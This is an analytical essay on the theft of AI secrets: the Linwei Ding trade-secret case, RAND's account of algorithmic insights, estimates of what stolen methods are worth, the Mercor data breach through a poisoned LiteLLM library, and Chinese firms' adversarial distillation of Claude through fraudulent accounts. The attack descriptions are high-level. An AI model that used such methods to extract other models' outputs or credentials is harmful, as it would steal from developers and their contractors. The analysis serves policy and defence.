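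The espionage case failed because the strongest evidence about the Chinese state came after the copying. Ding had finished the copying at issue by the start of May 2023, but a presentation citing national AI policy, the talent application, and a memo about selling to government agencies and universities all date from the end of that year. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that Chhabria said at a hearing it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. His order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" that the copying would benefit the Chinese state at the time he was doing it. Chhabria had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP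 Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that a defendant's ineptitude can also weaken proof of intent.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution to the victim. Chhabria also fined him $25,000 according to Business Today, but $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for what he now described as a "systematic, brazen effort", according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* and Mint.

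Federal guidelines raise the sentencing range for theft as the owner's loss grows, and they use the thief's gain instead only when there is a loss that the court can't reasonably determine. A range of zero to six months suggests that the court attributed little measurable loss to Google, which still had its files and had lost no known customers to Zhisuan.

Seven weeks later the State Department called the same episode significant. On 19 October it sanctioned Zhisuan under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, along with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, and three firms linked to it. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported the department's statement that Zhisuan had engaged in or benefited from "significant theft of trade secrets". This passage repeats the act's wording, as did the department's February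 statement on the Russian broker Operation Zero. It also specifies thefts on or after 5 January 2023, when the act became law, so it covers only the last four months of Ding's first series of uploads, along with his later copying.

China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said Chinese progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. But according to the indictment, Ding signed away 7% of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in exchange for capital.

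Under a no-theft pledge between states, the case would probably not count. Nothing in the public record shows that Chinese officials ordered the copying or knew about it at the time. If officials had accepted Ding into the Shanghai programme knowing what he had copied, a drafter would have to decide whether rewarding a thief afterwards amounts to supporting the theft, which the 2015 wording leaves unclear.

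### What a rival could have built

Prosecutors argued that the files were very valuable. Their expert witnesses testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of an AI supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence replied that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that Google had already published some of the information in patents. Ding's lawyer also said that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell any of the information.

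A rival would have had to treat the chip files and the software files differently. The indictment describes the chip material as instruction sets, protocols, specifications and design details. A competent chip company could learn from these why Google's engineers had made particular choices, and avoid some dead ends. It would still have to finish its own design and find a factory to make the chip. American export rules restrict Chinese designers' access to the foundries that make the most advanced AI chips, so many of these designers were limited more by manufacturing than by ideas.

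Engineers could have put the software documents to use sooner, because keeping thousands of chips busy is much the same problem whoever makes them. They would have had to rewrite most of the code, since Google's software controls Google's machines. Big Chinese companies were also already solving the problem. In February 2024, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Peking University publicly described a system that had trained a model on 12,288 Nvidia chips. Google itself had published a paper in April 2023 on a supercomputer with 4,096 of its TPUs.

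A newcomer such as Zhisuan would therefore have had the most to learn, but a start-up without ten thousand chips has little use for software that coordinates them. ByteDance had the chips but less to learn. The buyer with the most to gain was probably a Chinese chip designer trying to replace the Nvidia processors that export rules keep out of China. A new chip takes several years to develop, so documents from 2022 and 2023 could still have helped with chips that went on sale in 2026, whereas a model stolen in 2023 would by then have been far behind those anyone could download.

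No court needed to work any of this out, but a panel judging significance would have to. It could start with the trial record, which includes a list of the 105 documents, expert testimony on how much design work they would save, and evidence on how much was already public. The record does not cover what Chinese companies knew in 2023, because that wasn't an issue at the trial.

### RAND's account of algorithmic insights

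Much of what Ding took is a borderline case of what the field calls an algorithmic secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, defines an "insight" as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. It excludes weights, raw datasets, computing hardware and general knowledge that is already public. Google's cluster software arguably fits the definition, while the chip designs mostly count as hardware.

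They sort insights by the stage at which developers use them:

- **Pretraining and training.** These are improvements to the design of a model and the way it learns from its first huge body of data. The transformer, the architecture that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use, is the standard example. Better ways of cleaning data also belong here.
- **Post-training.** These techniques improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer.
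- **Inference and deployment.** These make a finished model run faster and more cheaply, or get better answers out of it. Storing the weights at lower precision does the former, and prompting the model to work through a problem in steps does the latter.

An insight's value to a thief depends partly on its transferability, meaning how easily it works on other models, chips and tasks, and partly on its shelf life, which ranges from a few weeks to years. Google's chip documents would score low on transferability because much of the detail concerned Google's own hardware.

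Other properties affect how hard an insight is to protect, such as its size and how many employees need it. An engineer can memorise a simple idea but not tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their May 2025 workshop of 20 experts thought that an idea as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Ding's method needed no hacking skill, and the participants rated human spying and careless or disloyal staff as highly feasible routes for every level of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

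The report mainly contrasts having a capable model with being able to build one. Stolen weights give a thief a capability that is ready to use, while a stolen insight gives a "generative advantage", because the thief can use the same method to improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training with human feedback. A thief who obtained the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made each new generation of their own models much more useful.

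The thief needs chips, data and good engineers to get that benefit, though not always many of them. A small team could afford to apply post-training and inference methods to a model it had downloaded. Because free models are only a few months behind the frontier, a stolen post-training method could help such a team within weeks, whereas a new architecture is useless without an expensive training run. A country with few chips would therefore gain more from stealing post-training methods than an architecture, which a country with many chips might want. The thief could also sell an insight to a stronger developer, so investigators can't judge a theft only by the thief's resources.

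They explain what makes an insight valuable but decline to estimate the impact of any particular theft. They mention that some forecasters have tried, citing Romeo Dean's work for the *AI 2027* scenario, and leave each company to decide which of its insights are sensitive. That is reasonable in a security manual, because a company can protect anything it is unsure about. But governments that want to know whether a theft was serious need at least a rough estimate of its impact.

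### What a year of secrets is worth

One can get a rough figure by converting better methods into computing power. Effective compute is the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A method that halves the computing needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

According to the studies RAND cites, algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. The computing used to train frontier models has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year. If a thief took everything a leading developer learned about algorithms in one year, and knew none of it beforehand, the theft would be equivalent to nearly tripling the thief's computing. A developer whose computing grows fivefold a year needs about eight months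 to gain as much.

In general, if algorithms improve effective compute by a factor of *a* each year:

months of compute growth = 12 × ln *a* ÷ ln 5

With *a* = 3 this gives 8.2 months, and with *a* = 6 it gives 13.4. Doubling the estimate of *a* adds only about five months, because the formula uses logarithms.

The actual rate is very uncertain. In December 2025 Epoch AI gave a range of 1 to 50 times a year. A factor of 1 would mean that algorithms contribute nothing and the secrets are worthless on this measure, while a factor of 50 would make a year of algorithmic progress worth almost two and a half years of compute growth. The rate is hard to estimate partly because researchers have to infer it by comparing models that also differ in size, training data and purpose. Some methods also help large models more than small ones, so no single rate applies to every developer.

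The thief also already has some of the year's improvements, because companies hire each other's staff, publish papers and study each other's products. The last column of the table assumes a thief whose methods are four months behind the leader's and who therefore gains only four months of improvements. Because the gains multiply, those four months are worth the cube root of the year's factor, or 1.44 instead of 3.

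| Yearly gain from algorithms | Value if all of it is new to the thief | Value if the thief is four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | 8.2 months | 2.7 months |
| 6 | 13.4 months | 4.5 months |
| 50 | 29.2 months | 9.7 months |

Even the last column gives the value only on the day of the theft. The thief would have found the same improvements on its own over about the next four months, so the advantage shrinks towards zero in that time. If its engineers needed those four months to build the stolen methods into a new training run, the thief would gain almost nothing. It would gain more if its own researchers were slower than the leader's, or if they would never have thought of some of the methods.

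China could already know most of the methods it might steal. Chinese models trail American ones by only about half as much as you would expect from China's shortage of chips. That would be hard to explain if Chinese developers were also far behind in methods, unless distillation has helped them even more than 80,000 Hours thinks.

The thief's supply of chips also limits the benefit. If a thief has an eighth of the owner's computing power and its methods are a year behind, and methods become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute is one twenty-fourth of the owner's. Stealing all the methods raises that to an eighth, which is a large improvement, but the thief can't go further without more chips. RAND's warning that stolen insights let a country "leapfrog resource constraints" is true relative to the country's own past, but the thief is still well behind an owner who keeps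 using the same methods on eight times as much hardware.

### From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The arithmetic depends on other developers finding the same methods at a steady pace. One recent case can be used to check how long one important method stayed exclusive. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available "reasoning model". OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting answers right, to teach it to work through a problem at length before replying. It published test results and the general idea, but not the details of the training. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive position.

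The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. It released the full version, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full o1 model that OpenAI had launched in December. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model, so after that a stolen copy of OpenAI's training method would have given little advantage in matching o1.

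Counting from o1's release, OpenAI's lead with the method lasted a little over four months, but a thief inside the company could have taken it much earlier. In November 2023 Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q\*, and in July 2024 it reported that the same project, by then named Strawberry, aimed at advanced reasoning. If Q\* was an early form of the o1 method, OpenAI may have had the lead for as long as fourteen months. If the thief needed four months to put the recipe to use, as in the example of Countries A and B, stealing it on the day o1 came out would have gained the thief about a week, and stealing it in November 2023 about ten months.

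How DeepSeek caught up so quickly is still disputed. One explanation is that it did so mostly on its own. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning technique that it later used for R1. OpenAI's launch of o1 then showed everyone that the approach worked at scale. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without studying worked examples. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as their example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

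OpenAI offered another explanation in late January 2025, when it said it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In the version of its paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek denied that it had trained R1 by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained text those models had written. OpenAI hid o1's working, which would have made its reasoning harder to copy, but ordinary answers could still have improved the model that DeepSeek started from. RAND also attributes part of DeepSeek's success to distillation from reasoning models, but the DeepSeek paper it cites for this instead describes using R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

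Money matters under either explanation. DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, and excludes earlier research and failed experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. Few thieves have that much to spend, so the 130 days measure how fast a strong rival closes a gap. A weaker state might have taken years, in which case it would have benefited more from R1's publication than from any theft.

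No public evidence suggests that DeepSeek stole the recipe itself. If DeepSeek worked out the method independently, buying the recipe from a spy in September 2024 would have saved it a few months at most. If it depended on OpenAI's answers, any rival that OpenAI had managed to block from those answers would have needed longer to work out the recipe, and would have gained more by stealing it.

The interval is also a single observation, and it concerns an unusually visible method. Anyone who used o1 could see that it spent time reasoning before answering and that its answers improved. A better way of choosing training data leaves no comparable sign in the finished product, so a rival might not know to look for it, and outsiders would have no release date to count from.

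## Training data: the Mercor breach of 2026

RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight excludes raw datasets, but a carefully made training set contains many of its maker's ideas about what to teach a model and how to grade it. In spring 2026 an extortion gang claimed to have stolen about four terabytes of data from Mercor, an American company that pays doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to write training material for AI developers. Mercor has confirmed that the breach affected those professionals' personal information. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that any developer's training data leaked.

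### Data that a rival could not easily gather

Distillation aside, developers hold five main kinds of training data: web text, licensed collections, users' conversations, expert-written tasks and practice environments.

Web text is the easiest to replace, since a rival can collect the same pages itself or start from Common Crawl, a free archive. Stealing a developer's copy would mainly save the rival the work of filtering. Developers also license collections from publishers and websites. These owners usually want more than one customer, so a thief would save only the fee, unless the owners refuse to deal with buyers from its country.

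Users' conversations are harder to replace. They show a developer what people want from its model and where it fails, and only a company with a popular product can collect them in bulk. ByteDance has a popular chatbot of its own, so it would gain less from stolen conversations than a developer with few users. Meta has collected related data from its own staff. It began recording their workplace activity in detail in April 2026 to improve its models, then paused the programme in June after the records became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026).

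For an expert-written task, a professional sets a difficult problem from their field, explains the solution and writes a rubric (a list of points for grading other answers). A rival can hire its own experts, but it needs time to find them, check their work and learn which problems are hard enough to teach a model something.

A practice environment is a simulated workplace where a model attempts a task many times and the training program rewards its successes. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes a developer that wants its model to make better slide decks and orders a clone of PowerPoint, with a rubric written by consultants and designers. For coding, vendors buy the private code of real companies, including old bugs and the engineers' fixes, and test whether a model can find the same fix. A rival could build its own PowerPoint clone but would struggle to replace the private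 code.

### What is known about the breach

The attack came through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. In late March, a group called TeamPCP planted code in the library that collected login credentials from machines that installed it. Developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, but the malicious code was removed within hours of being discovered (Nolan, 2026). Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. It was the first to acknowledge this publicly, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which monitors online attacks.

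The gang Lapsus$ claimed on 30 March to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the rest allegedly included candidate profiles and video interviews with experts. The alleged price was $1 million for a copy, and the gang could also sell the data to other buyers. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan could not establish how the gang got the data, though security researchers think TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$.

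In April, Mercor would not say whether the hackers had accessed customers' data. Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that it had completed its investigation. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter of the same date on the Massachusetts state website, told its experts that the incident had affected their personal information and offered them free credit monitoring. No news outlet appears to have confirmed since then that the hackers obtained a customer's datasets or project plans. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) described the breach as exposing the methods behind leading models, which goes beyond the public evidence.

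Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a WIRED report summarised in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, and had not resumed it by July. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether its own datasets had leaked, and said the breach had not affected its users' data, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating, and that a class action over the breach covered more than 40,000 people. Contractors have accused Mercor of training customers' models on material that may belong to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims.

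Nobody has publicly linked a government to the breach, so on the known facts it would not have violated a no-theft pledge. If a government bought the files from the gang, it would raise the question left open in Ding's case of whether paying a thief afterwards counts as supporting the theft. A foreign company that knowingly bought them could face sanctions under Executive Order 13694. A spy service would have no reason to publish samples, and Kannegieter also speculates that more skilled hackers may have broken into Mercor without announcing it.

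### What developers pay for expert data

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of a report by The Information. About 91% of that revenue, or about $560 million, came from developers of general-purpose AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $2.3 million a day. In September 2025, Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year.

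At that rate, the gang's asking price was less than Mercor paid its experts in half a day. Kannegieter made a similar comparison, using an earlier figure of $1.5 million a day, and thought the contractors' work might have cost many times the asking price. But the low price may also mean the gang had little expert-written data to sell, or didn't know what it had.

The cost of making the data is a poor guide to the thief's gain, because vendors sell many datasets "off the shelf" to several customers. ChinaTalk reports that American developers may pay up to four or five times more for an exclusive product, so that rivals can't buy the same one and learn how they train their models. If a dataset costs $1 million without exclusivity, a developer might pay an extra $3 million to $4 million for it to be exclusive. Stealing the ordinary version saves the thief $1 million, but stealing the exclusive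 version gives the thief something it could not have bought. The extra payment gives a rough idea of what the owner thought that secrecy was worth.

Chinese developers already buy a lot of this data. Forbes estimates that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces the figure to two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data services in general, with no separate amount for practice environments. ChinaTalk says it saw data showing that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes put Chinese customers' share of Mercor's revenue at about 2% in the second quarter, while Mercor's chief executive says it is less than 1%, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor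 also plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an American free-market advocacy group, wants Washington to restrict sales of AI data to China. "What once had to be stolen can increasingly be purchased," it wrote in a report covered by Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). The trade faced no serious regulatory obstacles when Forbes investigated it in August, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. If Washington restricted it, Chinese developers would have fewer lawful alternatives to theft, so stealing the same dataset would be more significant.

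### What two thousand tasks add to a model

Mercor has published experiments that show how much its data can improve a model. The experiments use a test described in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues, 2026), in which a model does the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, using realistic files and office software. The main score is the share of the test's 480 tasks that a model completes on a single attempt.

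In January 2026, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson reported in *Expert data drives model performance* that GLM-4.6, a free Chinese model, nearly doubled its test score after further training on 874 expert-written tasks, none of which appeared in the test. It had completed 3.8% of the test tasks beforehand. One test task was to check whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with American tax law. Before the training, GLM-4.6 took the company's documents at face value and approved the payments. Afterwards, it read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the sums and found that the company had overpaid one shareholder.

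The larger experiment, in Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), trained a bigger free model, Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, on 1,928 tasks. The model's score rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or from about 77 tasks to 131. If each training task took an expert ten hours at $100 an hour, the whole set would have cost about $1.9 million to write, less than Mercor now pays its contractors in a day.

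These figures come from Mercor, which sells the training tasks. It wrote both the tasks and the test in the same format, so some of the gain may come from learning what its rubrics reward. The model also did better on a separate test of computer tasks, but not on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Mercor has published the training program, the improved models and the test records, so outsiders can check the result, but it has not published the training tasks.

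Mercor also tested several training methods on a smaller model. The best single change added 3.9 points, while the full training raised each model's score by 10 to 12 points, and Mercor concluded that its data mattered more than the choice of method. But the full training used both the data and the better methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Fixing faults in the test software, without any training, raised the smaller model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7%, about as much as one pass through the training tasks would have done without the fixes. A rival with good engineers could therefore get some of the benefit without the data.

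Public data can be a useful alternative to buying such data. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, from the OpenThoughts-Agent project, describes a public set of 100,000 examples. The researchers used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored an average of 44.8% on seven tests of practical tasks, 3.9 points ahead of the strongest existing competitor. That gain can't be compared directly with Mercor's, because it is measured against another trained model. The researchers needed more than 100 experiments to work out which kinds of data helped, and a thief who stole a developer's notes on the same question could skip many of those experiments.

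Mercor's results also allow a rough estimate of how long such data stays useful. Before Mercor's training, GLM-4.6, released in September 2025, scored 3.8% on the test, and Qwen3.5, released about four and a half months later, scored 16.1%, an increase of about 2.7 points a month. At that pace, the 11 points Qwen3.5 gained from the training would equal about four months of progress. The estimate compares models from two companies, and improvements to the test software may account for part of the difference. If so, the models improved more slowly and the data would stay useful for longer. ChinaTalk expects the value to fade anyway, because a developer can eventually use a stronger model to make similar material.

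### Stolen recipes and dangerous skills

A terabyte holds about 1,000 hours of video, by Nolan's rule of thumb. If three of the gang's four terabytes were recorded interviews, they would hold 3,000 hours of job candidates describing their careers, which would barely improve a rival's model. If the instructions and rubric for each of Mercor's 1,928 tasks took up 10 kilobytes, they would total about 20 megabytes. The simulated company files that go with the tasks would need more space, but a thief could replace some of them.

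Records of a developer's orders to its data suppliers could be even smaller and more valuable. They might show which skills it plans to teach its next model, how many tasks it thinks each skill needs, and which environments it tried and dropped. Chinese developers reportedly buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. A stolen list of an American developer's best purchases would save them a lot of testing, and they could then buy many of the items lawfully. Such a list is an algorithmic secret, so it would probably stay useful for longer than any one dataset.

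Data that teaches a dangerous skill would matter for a different reason. Practice environments for breaking into power-grid controls, or expert advice on growing a dangerous virus, would have no equivalent on the open market. ChinaTalk warned about sales of environments for hacking and biology but, according to EconoTimes, did not establish that any reported sales covered those fields. It also cautioned that training a model to write code doesn't necessarily make it good at hacking.

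The owner of a stolen dataset could measure how dangerous it was by training the best free model on its own copy and testing the model's hacking or biology skills before and after, much as Mercor did with office work. If the trained model could do something that no free model could do before, the theft would be significant, however small the file. Stolen orders or project notes can't be tested this way, so investigators would have to ask the developer how much those documents revealed about its training.

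The public evidence about Mercor isn't enough to support either judgment. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are better placed to know what Mercor held about their projects, but none of them appears to have published what it found.

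## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns of 2024–2026

A developer that can't hire experts or buy their work can get training data by distilling another company's model. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether the companies stole anything.

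### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer chooses a skill to improve, such as programming, and collects thousands or millions of questions that require it. The developer sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if available. After removing duplicates and wrong answers, it trains the student to reproduce the rest.

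Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher was asked for Australia's capital and answered "Canberra", and the student gives that word a probability of 50%. The training program calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which here is 0.69. It then adjusts the student's weights slightly to lower the penalty, which falls to 0.11 when the probability reaches 90%. Repeating this for every token of every answer makes the student write more and more like the teacher.

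When Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised the term "distillation" in 2015, they had the student copy all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives Sydney a probability of 8% when asked for Australia's capital, the student learns that Sydney is the most likely mistake, as well as that Canberra is right. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the words it outputs, so the student learns less from each answer. Epoch AI calls "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on another model's outputs, although nearly everyone uses it.

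*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers also using the teacher, a stronger model, to invent practice problems, remove errors from existing datasets and grade the student's attempts. Grading matters most in reinforcement learning, where the grades determine which attempts earn rewards. A simple program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether the student has converted a large piece of software into another programming language without losing any features.

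Distillation is routine when the provider permits it. Big developers distill their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers make custom versions of its models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation to build its open-weight model Olmo 3. DeepSeek trained several small models on the answers of its own R1, and R1's licence lets anyone do the same. American officials accept these uses as legitimate. They object to distillation that breaks the provider's rules, which CNAS and others call adversarial distillation.

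### The accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its Claude models in this way. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three companies could not have bought access openly.

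MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total, and focused on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis, image recognition and models that operate a computer. DeepSeek had a little over 150,000, less than 1%, but it used Claude in more varied ways. It had Claude write out reasoning step by step and grade answers against rubrics. It also asked for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer users away from such subjects.

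Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence, using records that it linked to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion. It supports American export controls on chips, and it argued in the same post that rapid Chinese progress didn't show that the controls had failed, because the progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. But CNAS notes that OpenAI has also named Chinese companies, and that Google has reported similar activity without naming anyone.

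Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Google, by contrast, took nineteen months to discover what Linwei Ding had copied. A provider that spots distillation can close the accounts and stop the thief from learning any more. This partly meets Paul Nitze's standard of denying a violator the benefit, but the provider can't recover the answers it has already sent.

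The US government made its fullest accusation on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency), CISA (which helps protect the country's computer networks) and the FBI wrote that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's disclosure, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

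The agencies said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already made the same accusation, according to The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026). By the middle of 2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic had separately accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

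The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its base model, V3. But two of the twelve, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period, in August and September 2025. Most of the others appeared after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence, so training on its answers would normally be allowed. None of this disproves the main charge, but investigators could not use the lists as they stand to decide which copying broke a rule.

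### How much text the companies took

Anthropic counted exchanges, but a student model learns from the text in them, and exchanges vary widely in length. If the average was 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, in an estimate quoted by CNAS, put the total at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That implies about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for programming, where a single request may include several files of code. The table applies both the 2,000-token average and the range implied by Lambert's estimate to each company, assuming that all three had exchanges of the same average length.

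| Company | Exchanges | At 2,000 tokens each | At Lambert's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 122–325 billion |

These are small amounts for the first and largest stage of training. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 32 billion tokens would be about 0.2% of that total and 400 billion would be less than 3%.

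These volumes look much larger when compared with the later stages of training. Epoch AI thinks about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1 into another model, and suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. CNAS cites an Epoch estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for all the worked examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. MiniMax took four times that many even under the lowest assumption in the table, while DeepSeek took fewer than 6.4 billion under every assumption. CNAS divides Lambert's total among the three companies and concludes that the volume exceeds R1's examples "by orders of magnitude", but an equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large, and DeepSeek's share was much smaller than that.

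The token count may also overstate how much was useful. In programming work, each request usually repeats the conversation so far, so adding up everything sent and received counts the same text many times. Some of the traffic may also not have been for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and check its own software. Such use speeds up a company's work, but its model learns from the results only if the company saves them and trains on them. Anthropic does not say whether its count of 13 million exchanges includes such use.

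The number of exchanges can also understate a campaign's value. When Claude grades a student model's attempts at hard problems, each grade may be only a few tokens long, yet the grades determine what the student learns. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges included grading of this kind. Those exchanges could have been worth more to DeepSeek than a million exchanges of routine code, though nobody outside the company can tell.

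### What the copying added to the models

The best public evidence on the effect of distillation comes from a case that nobody disputes. Epoch AI examined versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. Smaller versions fell further behind R1. The one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA.

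These results fit the White House's view of the Chinese copies. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted by Defense One (2026), Kratsios wrote that models made in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He was concerned that foreign companies could use them to release much cheaper products that appeared to perform comparably on selected tests. Epoch AI also warns that a student model that has learned to do well on well-known tests may be considerably worse at everything else.

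Epoch also tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. Judged by MATH alone, distillation seemed to replace nearly all the computing needed for pretraining, but judged by GPQA the saving was only severalfold. Broader comparisons also showed more modest savings. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests while using a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so Epoch treats that saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from larger ones, do only slightly worse in some comparisons. For example, people who saw answers from both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 about 56% of the time.

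Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation would make a tenfold disadvantage in computing "several times" smaller but would not remove it. A disadvantage of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI together.

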